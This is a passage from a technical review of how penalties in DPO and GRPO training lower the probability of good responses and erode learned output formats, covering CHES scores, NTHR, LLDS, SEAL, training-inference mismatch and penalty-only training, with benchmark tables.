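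In runs without the initial SFT, the falls in probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. In runs with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever-wider one, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.87.

### What other prompts add

Most training uses many prompts, and Razin and colleagues also work out how one pair affects the preferred token of another. For one-token responses, the effect of a second prompt $\tilde x$ is proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' hidden embeddings times

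$$\mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_w]-\mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_l]+\pi(\tilde y_l\mid x)-\pi(\tilde y_w\mid x)$$

where the tildes mark the second prompt's tokens. The similarity was positive for every pair of prompts they checked in the dataset about ends and means, so the sign of the formula usually decides the direction.

The formula is negative if the second prompt's dispreferred token is the first prompt's preferred one. This can easily happen in safety training, where a developer might prefer a refusal when a user asks for help breaking into an email account, but penalise the same refusal when a user asks for help recovering their own account. The more similarly the model represents the two requests, the more training on the second pair reverses the effect of training on the first.

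The formula can also be negative when the two pairs have no token in common. If the model already assigns the second prompt's preferred token a higher probability than its dispreferred one on the first prompt, training on the second pair also shifts probability towards that preferred token on the first prompt. So adding data can worsen displacement even when none of it contradicts the rest.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

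When responses have many tokens, every token of the dispreferred response can interfere with every token of the preferred one. The preferred response's tokens also affect each other, usually to its benefit. Adding up these effects exactly requires a weight $\alpha$ for every pair of tokens. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these weights were positive on average, and they set every weight to one to simplify the sum.

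The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how much the two responses overlap, and the second measures how much the preferred response overlaps with itself. A higher score predicts a stronger downward push on the preferred response's probability. The full formula contains other terms, so the sign of the score alone doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls.

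In an invented two-dimensional example, the preferred response is a two-token refusal with hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. All responses share the first hidden embedding, because it represents only the prompt.

| Dispreferred response | Hidden embeddings | Sum | CHES | CHES adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 − 5 = −4 | −1.00 |
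| Longer refusal | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 7 − 5 = +2 | −0.08 |

The score is much higher when the dispreferred response is another refusal. Training on that pair teaches the model little about whether to refuse, and most of the penalty falls on features that the preferred refusal also has. The same thing happened in the safety experiment where DPO lowered the refusal rate.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues computed it for pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They picked five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained models with DPO on each subset separately. In every model, the preferred responses lost more log-probability when the subset's scores were higher. In the lowest-scoring subset, the preferred responses gained log-probability. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict which pairs caused displacement: the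 number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the similarity of the last hidden embeddings alone.

Part of this success may come from length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, and low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. The comparison did not include length as a separate predictor. When Razin and colleagues later filtered safety data, they used a length-adjusted score, shown in the last column of the example. It divides the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length.

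### The version for GRPO

GRPO compares two groups of answers instead of two single ones. Deng and colleagues extend the analysis to this case and look for a milder failure, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when a correct response loses log-probability or gains less than a small amount $\epsilon$. This definition is looser than the one for DPO, and how many responses meet it depends on $\epsilon$.

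For a given correct response, their score has the same structure as CHES:

$$a_-\sum_{j}\sum_{k,k'}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k,h_{j,k'}\rangle \;-\; a_+\sum_{i}\sum_{k,k''}\alpha_{k,k''}\,\langle h_k,h_{i,k''}\rangle$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of the correct response in question. The first sum compares these tokens with those of all incorrect responses $j$, and the second compares them with those of all correct responses $i$, including the response in question. The factors $a_-$ and $a_+$ are the sizes of GRPO's advantages for incorrect and correct responses (1.73 and 0.58 in the email example).

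Unlike CHES, the GRPO score keeps the error-similarity weights, so it can separate harmful from helpful interference. In the counting problem, CHES would count the penalised "8" against the correct solution only because the contexts are similar, while the GRPO score counts it in the solution's favour.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the questions whose correct answers gain least from a GRPO step. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 57 competition questions, five of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten with the smallest gains, an overlap of 50%, compared with 17.5% expected from a random ranking. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 47 questions, the overlap was 60%, compared with 21.3% for a random ranking. The score is clearly informative, but it missed four or five of the ten questions with the smallest gains in each test.

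The derivation assumes that every response starts with a different token, which is false whenever a model starts all its answers with the same tag. The score also leaves out the terms that depend on the direction of the output vectors, and those terms raised the probability of "Yes" in the three-token example. The score is therefore better for finding which questions are affected by interference than for predicting which answers become more likely instead.

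### One update at a time

The ranking test used the single-update experiments mentioned earlier, which measure how one GRPO step on a question, with and without the penalties, changes the log-probability of the correct answers. Deng and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with questions from the MATH dataset, and on the DeepSeek model with older problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They sampled eight answers to each question, kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, and restored the original parameters after every step.

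In the DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a substantial share of the questions became less likely after the full GRPO step. In the two Qwen models, many correct answers became barely more likely. Removing the penalties made the increase in probability several times larger for many of these questions.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, some correct answers gained more probability with the penalties than without them. Deng and colleagues suggest two reasons, both consistent with the theory. Some error-similarity weights are negative, so penalising a wrong token can directly raise the probability of a correct one. The squeezing effect can also raise the probability of a correct answer if it is already the most likely one.

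Incorrect answers to the worst-affected questions tended to be nearly right. One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The incorrect answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 at the last step and counted eight instead of nine. In another case, the DeepSeek model reached the right answer several times but kept checking it until it ran out of space.

In a third example, the smallest model was asked for the greatest integer $n$ with $n^2-11n+24\le 0$. It factored the expression, tested each interval and correctly concluded that $n$ is 8. It then wrote that the answer "in boxed format" was 8, but left out the box that the scorer looks for. The scorer marked the answer as wrong, so GRPO penalised the whole derivation, and the step raised the probability of correctly formatted answers to the same question very little.

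The same mathematics applies when a penalty for harmful content falls on a good format, but the size of the effect may differ. A small model often predicts the steps of a derivation with low confidence, so those steps have substantial error-similarity weights, whereas its prediction errors on a well-learned tag are small.

### Penalising fewer tokens

If only some tokens in a bad answer interfere with the good ones, it should help to penalise those tokens less. Deng and colleagues built a method on this idea and named it negative token hidden reward, or NTHR. For each token in an incorrect answer, the training program adds up its weighted similarity to all tokens in the correct answers:

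$$s_{j,k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},h_{j,k'}\rangle$$

A high value means that penalising the token would lower the probability of the correct answers. To set a threshold, the program averages this value over the tokens of each correct answer and takes the lowest average. If the value of a token in an incorrect answer exceeds the threshold, the program reduces the token's penalty by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1.

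For full training runs, Deng and colleagues set this factor to $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The selected tokens receive no penalty when half of the answers are correct, and most of it when nearly all or nearly none are. The method needs only hidden embeddings that GRPO already computes, and took about 22 of the 522 seconds in each training step for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The selected tokens made sense in the examples. In the problem about primes, they included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the answer with the missing box, they included the main steps and the correct 8. In an answer with an error in its fifth step, the wrong words scored low, so they kept their full penalty.

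Deng and colleagues first repeated the single-update experiments without the penalty on the selected tokens. The probability of correct answers rose more than under ordinary GRPO for every question tested. Removing the penalty on an equal number of random tokens helped only a little, so the benefit depended on which tokens were chosen, not just on the smaller total penalty.

Full training runs on mathematics problems gave smaller improvements. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

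| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR did better in all five comparisons, which is encouraging, but the individual gains are fragile. The largest gain, for the three-billion-parameter model, comes entirely from a benchmark of American Mathematics Competitions problems, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. Scores on that benchmark change in steps of 2.5 points, so the difference is probably five questions out of 40. The same model did worse with NTHR on two of the other four benchmarks.

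The results also depend on how the selected penalties are scaled. When Deng and colleagues multiplied them by $p$ instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 40.60, below ordinary GRPO. Multiplying them by $1-p$ gave 42.66, the best result for that model. Qwen2.5-3B scored higher with $p$ (36.54) than with $1-p$ (34.68).

Removing the penalties altogether gave a worse result over a full run, even though they had held back correct answers in single steps. In the run mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.84 without penalties, 1.3 percentage points below the 41.14 it averaged with ordinary GRPO. A single AIME problem corresponds to half of that difference, so this result is no more reliable than the gains from NTHR. But the average was also more than a point below ordinary GRPO, at 40.00, when the program reduced the penalty on every token of the incorrect answers instead of a selection.

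Results from a single training step can differ from those of a full run because the two are evaluated differently. The single-step experiments track the probability of particular correct answers that the model has already produced. A benchmark score depends on which answers are most probable under the model on new problems, so lowering the probability of a likely wrong answer can raise the score even if the sampled correct answers become no more probable.

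The full runs were also short, at 40 to 45 steps for the larger models and 105 for the smallest. No model had more than three billion parameters, and all were trained on problems with a checkable answer. Testing whether this kind of interference can build up until a model loses a learned behaviour would require longer runs.

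## Training runs that lost a learned format

Longer training runs show that a learned format can disappear, although it is harder to establish why.

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to red-team, which means to probe other AI systems for weaknesses. In each turn of a conversation, the model had to write its reasoning and then a message, each marked by a tag. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), almost all of its outputs had both parts. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, the share missing one of them grew to over 70%. Guo and colleagues called this format unlearning.

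One hypothesis is that the model lost the format because penalties also fell on correct tags. Early in training, about 60% of the conversations had a negative advantage, and many of the tags in those conversations were correct.

The 60% figure doesn't imply a net penalty on the tags, because the advantages in a group add up to zero however many conversations fail. But when conversations have several turns, most tags follow text that differs between conversations, so the rewards and penalties on them cancel less reliably.

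### Three ways to treat the format tokens

Guo and colleagues compared three training runs that differed in how they masked the format tokens. Masking a token removes its term from the loss, so the token's own advantage no longer changes the model, but the token stays in the model's context.

| Masking scheme | Tags in rewarded conversations | Tags in penalised conversations | Malformed conversations |
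|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trained | Trained | Nearly 100% within 40 steps |
| Static | Masked | Masked | Almost 100% after 60 steps |
| Adaptive | Trained | Masked | Below 50% for most of training |

Without masking, the reward fell to near zero. With adaptive masking, it rose steadily.

The last column counts a conversation as malformed if any of its turns is malformed, so its numbers look worse than a count of single outputs would. If turns failed independently, a 13% failure rate per turn would make half of all five-turn conversations malformed. The model with adaptive masking may therefore have formatted most of its turns correctly.

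Static masking removed the direct penalties on the tags but delayed the loss of the format by only about 20 steps. Penalties on other tokens must therefore also have damaged the tags. This fits the earlier calculation, in which penalising the word "Sure" after a tag lowered the tag's probability more than penalising the tag itself.

Static and adaptive masking differ only in whether rewarded conversations train the tags, so the gap between their results suggests that rewarding the format matters. Adaptive masking keeps the upward pushes on the tags and removes the downward ones that would normally offset them. In a group of ten with four successes, the advantages on a shared tag add up to +4.9 instead of zero. This works like a small format bonus in every group that contains a success. Such a bonus would counteract erosion from any source, so the success of adaptive masking doesn't show where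 the erosion came from.

*TTPO* (2026) gives a similar account of what rewards do. It argues that in standard GRPO, rewards for good answers offset mistaken penalties on correct tokens in bad ones. Its own method applies GRPO only to bad answers, which removes this offset. To limit the damage, it penalises only half of the tokens in each bad answer, chosen mainly for their low probability. A well-learned tag would usually escape the penalty, without anyone having to list the format tokens in advance.

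Static masking may also have removed the KL term's pull towards the SFT model. In Guo and colleagues' published objective, the mask multiplies both the advantage term and the KL term. If their code follows this formula, static masking removed the pull at every format token, while adaptive masking removed it only in penalised conversations. Comparing the two methods would then mix the effect of rewards with the effect of the KL term.

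### Malformed outputs that nobody penalised

Guo and colleagues discarded malformed outputs before each update, so these outputs were never penalised. This may have made the problem worse, because penalising a rare output that lacks a tag strongly raises the probability of the tag. As more outputs became malformed, discarding them also left fewer conversations to train on.

In the run with static masking, training did not directly raise or lower the probability of the tags, but that probability could still drift whenever a penalty or reward changed the shared parameters. The three runs do not separate the effects of penalties from those of rewards. A further run could do so by masking the tags everywhere and training only on rewarded conversations. If the format still disappeared, penalties would not be necessary for format unlearning. Another run could keep the malformed outputs and penalise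 them, to measure how much of the format loss came from discarding them.

A related failure occurred in a diffusion language model, which fills in many hidden tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. *dUltra* (2025) used GRPO to train a planner that selects which tokens to fill in at each step, but the planner quickly stopped filling in any. The suggested cause is that GRPO penalised overly cautious attempts as a whole, including their correct choices to fill in a token. For example, if the planner filled in three tokens when it could safely have filled in five, the penalty discouraged filling in those three. The remedy was to ignore attempts that scored far below average. This cause is also a hypothesis, but the remedy acts on the penalties themselves, so it addresses the suspected problem more directly than masking tags does.

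### An older habit behind the new format

A format can also be fragile because the model learned a different one earlier. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an image and video model, to answer questions about long videos. The model had to put its reasoning, its requests for video clips and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The researchers taught it this format with SFT, then trained it with GRPO.

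With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model kept the format almost perfectly. GRPO needs varied answers, so they were sampled at random with a temperature of 0.7 (lower temperatures favour likely tokens more). Within a few GRPO steps, the sampled answers averaged only about 0.1 out of 1 for format. The model often used a differently named tag for its clip requests, left out closing tags and stopped writing the answer section.

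Yang and colleagues attribute this to tool-use habits from before their SFT stage that resurfaced under random sampling. They tried to avoid the conflict by using the other tag in SFT instead, but during reinforcement learning the model then wrote the original tag more often than the one SFT had taught it.

Yang and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose tool-use habits are much weaker. Its format stayed near-perfect under the same settings, but it never requested a clip. They point out that the two models differ in other ways too. The older model's task was also easier, because without requesting clips it could not get the request tags wrong.

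The gap between greedy and sampled answers may have existed before GRPO, so it doesn't prove that GRPO damaged the format. Suppose a model gives each of six required tags a probability of 0.7. It writes all six every time under greedy decoding, but only 12% of the time when it samples from those probabilities. Researchers have to sample at the training temperature before and after GRPO to measure its effect. The red-teaming run is better evidence that reinforcement learning can destroy a format, because the share of malformed outputs started near zero and grew during training.

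A penalty could also push a model back to a tag it inherited from earlier training. When the penalty lowers the probability of the newer tag, most of that probability goes to the most likely alternative, which could be the older tag. The reward in the video experiment already included a format score, so a failure to penalise malformed answers can't explain the result there.

### How search agents collapsed

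Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on NTHR, studied a more general breakdown in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They used the training set-up of Search-R1, in which a model writes its reasoning and puts a search query between tags. The model then reads the retrieved passages and either searches again or answers. It earns a reward if its answer exactly matches the reference answer.

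They trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with three or seven billion parameters and with or without prior instruction training. All four collapsed within 300 steps of ordinary GRPO, and the reward dropped to zero. The probability of correct responses gave an earlier warning:

| Phase | Probability of correct responses | Reward | Size of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stagnation | Almost flat | Rises | Not given |
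| Steady decay (about steps 60–120) | Falls slowly | Still rises | Stable |
| Acceleration (after about step 120) | Falls sharply | Starts to fall, then collapses | Grows rapidly |

A developer who watched only the reward would have seen no sign of a problem until shortly before the collapse. The format gave little warning either. In the two three-billion-parameter models whose behaviour Deng and colleagues plotted, response length and the share of responses with valid searches stayed nearly constant during a rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. The red-teaming model lost its format early, whereas the search agents appear to have kept theirs until their text as a whole began to degrade.

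A penalised response can closely resemble a rewarded one. Asked twice who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League, the model searched with nearly the same query and found the answer both times. In one response it wrote "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward. In the other it wrote "North Queensland", so GRPO penalised the whole response, including the successful search.

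During training, wrong responses increasingly began with a correct action. Deng and colleagues counted the first action as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct response. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses met this test. The probability of the first action also fell faster than that of the second, and dropped below it at around step 110.

The overlap better explains a stall in the probability of good searches than a fall. If nearly all correct responses and 60% of wrong ones begin with a good search, good searches are more common among rewarded responses than penalised ones, so the direct updates should make them more likely overall. For their probability to fall, penalties must have more influence per unit of advantage than rewards.

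Deng and colleagues argue that wrong responses have a larger effect on other responses than correct ones do, because the model gives wrong responses a lower probability and less probable tokens have larger prediction errors. After about step 80, wrong responses were consistently less probable than correct ones. The retrieved passages add to this problem because they remain in the context, though training does not update the model on them, and their unfamiliar text makes the model less certain of what to write next. In a test on 50 questions, each additional round of searching lowered the probability of the responses.

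The damage from penalties can reinforce itself. Penalties lower the probability of correct responses, which makes the model less certain and increases its prediction errors, so the next penalties do more damage. Deng and colleagues call this the "LLD Death Spiral", after lazy likelihood displacement. The decline accelerates, as in the calculation where a tag loses probability slowly at first and then faster, but here it also spreads between responses.

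The single-update experiment was repeated at different points in the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, starting from 50 questions, to test whether the damage grows. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less probable for more than half of the questions. This is good evidence that the model becomes more vulnerable as training continues. But each update combined rewards and penalties, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

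Near the end of the run, the model produced nonsense. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it gave one good response with a short thought, a single search and the answer "Sam-I-Am". In another response, it wrote a long string of barely connected words and didn't issue a valid search. After the software returned an error message explaining the tags, the model searched correctly but still gave a wrong answer. The format error in this response was part of a wider loss of coherence, so protecting only the tags would not have been enough.

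### LLDS: keeping good responses probable

Deng and colleagues developed LLDS, a remedy that adds a term to the loss when good responses become less probable. It covers every response with an advantage of zero or more, including those in groups where all responses scored the same and GRPO itself gives no signal.

For each token $k$ of action $t$ in response $i$, the training program computes how much log-probability the token has lost since the model sampled it:

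$$\Delta_{i,t,k} = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t,k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t,k})$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and all the preceding text, which the formula leaves out. The program adds up the losses and gains over an action, such as one search query with the reasoning before it. If the action as a whole has gained probability, the program leaves it alone. If it has lost probability, the program adds up the losses of the tokens that fell and ignores the gains of the others:

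$$L_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_{i,t,k} > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_{i,t,k})$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in these responses. The program multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$, usually 0.2, and adds the product to the GRPO loss.

In an invented example, an action has four tokens. Two lose 0.30 and 0.05 of log-probability, and the other two gain 0.10 and 0.05. The action loses 0.20 overall, so LLDS adds the two losses, 0.35, to the sum. If the token that gained 0.10 had gained 0.50 instead, the action would have gained 0.20 overall and LLDS would have added nothing.

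Deng and colleagues split each batch of 512 into two updates of 256. Before the first update, the current model is identical to the one that sampled the responses, so every $\Delta$ in the formula is zero and LLDS has no effect. LLDS can act only on the second update, after the first has changed the probabilities of the remaining responses, which is the kind of interference the theory describes.

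The LLDS weight has to be large enough to prevent collapse. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training collapsed at around step 200 without LLDS and at around step 220 with a weight of 0.01, but it remained stable for at least 500 steps with a weight of 0.2. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
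| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

The paper's largest reported gain, 45.2%, came from a variant called LLDS-MA on the three-billion-parameter base model. That model tended to search only once before answering, so LLDS-MA protects the tokens of the final answer less than those of the reasoning and searches until the model searches about twice per question. The average score rose to 0.440, which is 41% higher than the 0.312 in the table. The reported 45.2% instead corresponds to a baseline of 0.303, the score of a GRPO model trained on only one of the two datasets.

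The GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 work and use the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gains don't come from comparing LLDS with a broken model. Some of the gains may still come from longer training. The exact form of the gate matters less. In one comparison on the base model, ordinary GRPO scored 0.303. Penalising every token that lost probability raised this to 0.321, a gate on the whole response gave 0.323, and the standard gate on each action gave 0.332.

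LLDS shows that training can continue if good responses do not lose probability. It doesn't show that penalties lowered their probability, because LLDS counteracts a decline from any cause. It resembles a KL term that acts in one direction and only on good responses. The ordinary KL term in these runs was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so a stronger one might also have prevented some of the damage.

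### Format errors that come in waves

Training can also produce a repeating cycle instead of a collapse. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found this in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families that they trained to do simulated household chores through text, shop on a simulated website and answer questions with a search tool. The models quickly learned to write valid actions, and entropy fell. Entropy then rose sharply, valid trajectories (complete sequences of actions) became less likely, and format errors and repeated sentences became more common. Later, entropy fell again, but the format errors sometimes remained or increased.

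Their explanation is also interference. For $G$ trajectories sampled for the same task, they derive the average change in log-probability, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ measures how closely the gradient of trajectory $j$ aligns, on average, with the gradients of the whole group. Since the advantages add up to zero, the average falls when penalised trajectories align with the group more than rewarded ones do. The derivation covers all the parameters of the network, so it avoids the earlier simplification of treating the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable.

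Li and colleagues measured this alignment around one surge of entropy in a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the shopping task. Just before the surge, penalised trajectories aligned with the group more than rewarded ones did. Afterwards, the difference was much weaker and partly reversed. The timing fits their explanation that sampling becomes more varied during the surge and the trajectories then interfere less, but one surge is not enough to show that the alignment caused it.

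Format errors can persist because a trajectory with a malformed action may still succeed, in which case GRPO reinforces the error along with the rest of the trajectory. In the household and shopping tasks, success earned 10 points and a format error subtracted 0.1. Suppose four of eight trajectories succeed, and one of the four contains a single format error. Its advantage is 0.985, compared with 1.005 for each of the other three successful trajectories, so GRPO reinforces it almost as strongly.

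To reduce the interference, Li and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts from the hidden embeddings whether a token belongs to a correct or an incorrect trajectory. Training the model and the classifier together makes the embeddings of the two types of trajectory less similar. The method, SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning), made the entropy curves smoother and reduced repeated sentences.

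SEAL's effect on performance varied between models. Over three runs on the shopping task, the average success rate of the three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 67.1% to 77.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 77.0% to 77.7%, which is within the variation between runs. A one-billion-parameter Llama model had a success rate of zero after ordinary GRPO and 79.7% with SEAL. These results suggest that separating good and bad trajectories can stabilise training, but they don't show how much SEAL reduces format errors.

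### Numerical mismatch as another cause

Training can also collapse because of training-inference mismatch, which has little to do with how similar good and bad responses are. Most developers sample responses with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. The mismatch arises because the two programs round and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same parameters.

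*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect of mismatch between the sampling and training programs' probabilities, using VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with either VeXact or a standard sampling program. The reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the standard program, but rose to 0.534 with VeXact. The runs differed only in the mismatch, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make training collapse.

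The same happened with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with the standard program it dropped to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered and eventually fell to almost zero. The mismatch also distorted the update more for penalised tokens than for rewarded ones, so some of the damage it causes may come through the penalties.

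Another result from VeXact conflicts with the theory of interference. In the first ten steps of training on simple mathematics problems, 17.3% of tokens changed in probability against the sign of their advantage when the standard program did the sampling, and reportedly none did with VeXact. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that nearly half of tokens moved in the opposite direction after a single GRPO step. The VeXact result also can't hold for every token, because if a rewarded and a penalised answer share the same opening tag after the same prompt, the tag's probability cannot rise for one and fall for the other. The measurement may have left out such cases, so it is weak evidence against interference.

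Deng and colleagues considered mismatch as an explanation for their search agents' collapse but rejected it for two reasons. PPO was comparatively stable in similar settings, which mismatch doesn't explain, and the reward began to fall before the final collapse, which suggested to them a deeper problem with the optimisation. The second reason is weak because the reward also fell long before the final collapse in the GRPO run with mismatch. The first is stronger, but PPO differs from GRPO in several ways, including its separate estimate of value at every token, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

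Mismatch and interference may also reinforce each other. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that mismatch acts like a shift in a token's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and that the model's confidence affects the size of this shift much less than it affects the resulting ratio of probabilities. A shift of 0.5 would raise a probability of 0.98 to 0.988, an increase of less than 1%, but would raise a probability of 0.1 to about 0.155, an increase of 55%. If interference makes a model less certain of its tags or searches, the same numerical mismatch therefore distorts their updates more.

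*Beyond Precision* (2026) also found that mismatch changes during training, and proposed controlling it by adjusting the learning rate. A growing mismatch could therefore be partly a symptom of a model that is already becoming unstable.

The experiments so far have not tested the two explanations against each other. The VeXact comparisons used mathematics problems, where the model has no search tags to lose. The search agents were trained with a standard sampling program, so mismatch was probably present throughout. Training the search agents with VeXact, which removes the mismatch, once with penalties and once without, would separate the causes. If the agents collapsed only with penalties, interference from penalties would be the more likely explanation.

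## Training runs in which penalties left learned behaviour intact

Other models have gone through heavy penalties without this kind of damage, including two that learned from penalties alone.

### Penalties without rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers per problem. They ignored the correct answers and gave every wrong one a score of −1, so neither model was ever rewarded. They also left out the KL term and the usual subtraction of the mean score. Subtracting the mean from identical scores would have made every advantage zero.

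In one way this is a harsher test than GRPO, because no rewards offset the penalties on tokens that right and wrong answers share.

The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues drew $n$ answers to each problem (256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B), counted the $c$ correct ones and averaged this quantity over all problems:

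$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 0.5. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a high $k$, the measure shows whether the model can still reach a correct answer at all, so it would reveal the loss of rarely used solutions.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

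| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone produced 95% of GRPO's gain in accuracy on MATH and did not lower pass@256, while training on rewards alone lowered it by 5.7 points. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% means two more problems solved.

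Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer without doing so (non-thinking mode). Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. Training with penalties alone brought its pass@1 on the MATH test problems to 94.0%, close to the original model's 94.5% in thinking mode and about the same as the 93.9% reached with GRPO. Rewarding only correct answers did not improve the model and considerably lowered its pass@k on MATH.

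Their explanation is that the probability taken from penalised steps goes to steps that were already likely, which include the right one if the model can solve the problem. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, so they don't disturb what it has learned well. In line with this, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed close to its original level under penalties alone but fell quickly under rewards alone. A model already likely to comply with a harmful request would not benefit in the same way.

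These runs also give indirect evidence about format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and a scorer that looks for the box would have marked unboxed answers wrong, so the high scores suggest that the models kept using it. But a box is a simple format, and it was the only one the models had to produce. In the Qwen3-4B runs, the prompt already contained an empty pair of reasoning tags, so the model did not have to write them and no penalty could apply to them directly.

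Zhu and colleagues saw a decline after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, but not when they also included rewards at a tenth of their normal weight. They conclude that long runs may need some rewards, and suggest that penalties alone could serve as a warm-up. The red-teaming runs are consistent with this, since the model kept its format best when training on rewarded conversations still included the tags.

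### Models that penalties alone did not improve

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. They trained each for 300 steps on a larger set of mathematics problems, using only penalties, only rewards, or both (with DAPO, the GRPO variant).

| Model | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
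| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No steady progress; some garbled text | Fell sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Tang and colleagues conclude that penalties alone help only certain models. They suggest that this approach works for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its training before reinforcement learning included a lot of reasoning data. They attribute the garbled text to penalties that kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the probability went to good alternatives instead.

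Penalties alone made the DeepSeek model worse, even though it was the best reasoner of the three. After GRPO, it averaged 58.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A starting model's strength in mathematics therefore does not by itself explain why penalties left learned behaviour intact in other runs. The DeepSeek model may, however, have differed in some other way that matters, such as how confident it was in its mistakes.

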